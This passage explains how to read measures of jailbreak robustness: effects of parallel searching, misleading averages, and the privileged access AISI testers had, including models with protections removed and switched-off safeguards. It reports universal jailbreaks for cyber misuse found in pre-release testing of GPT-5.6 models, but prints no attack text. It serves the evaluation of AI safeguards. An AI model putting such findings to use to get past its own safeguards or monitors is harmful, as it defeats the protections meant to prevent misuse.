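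Published times also depend on how many people search. If each person's search takes 100 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, 50 people working in parallel will have their first success after about two hours, even though the safeguard is the same. The average can also mislead if it includes only the people who succeeded. Suppose ten people search for up to 20 hours, and two succeed, after 5 and 15 hours. Their average is 10 hours, but the whole group worked 180 hours, or 90 hours per discovery. Total hours divided by discoveries is the safer figure.

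Expert testers may also have help that an outsider lacks. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policies on biological misuse and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement during the tests so that AISI could study individual parts. Real attackers would work without this information and might lose their accounts while searching for an attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

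How robust the GPT-5.6 models look depends on whether an attacker's effort is measured in hours, dollars or computation. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's search. Yet according to Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.
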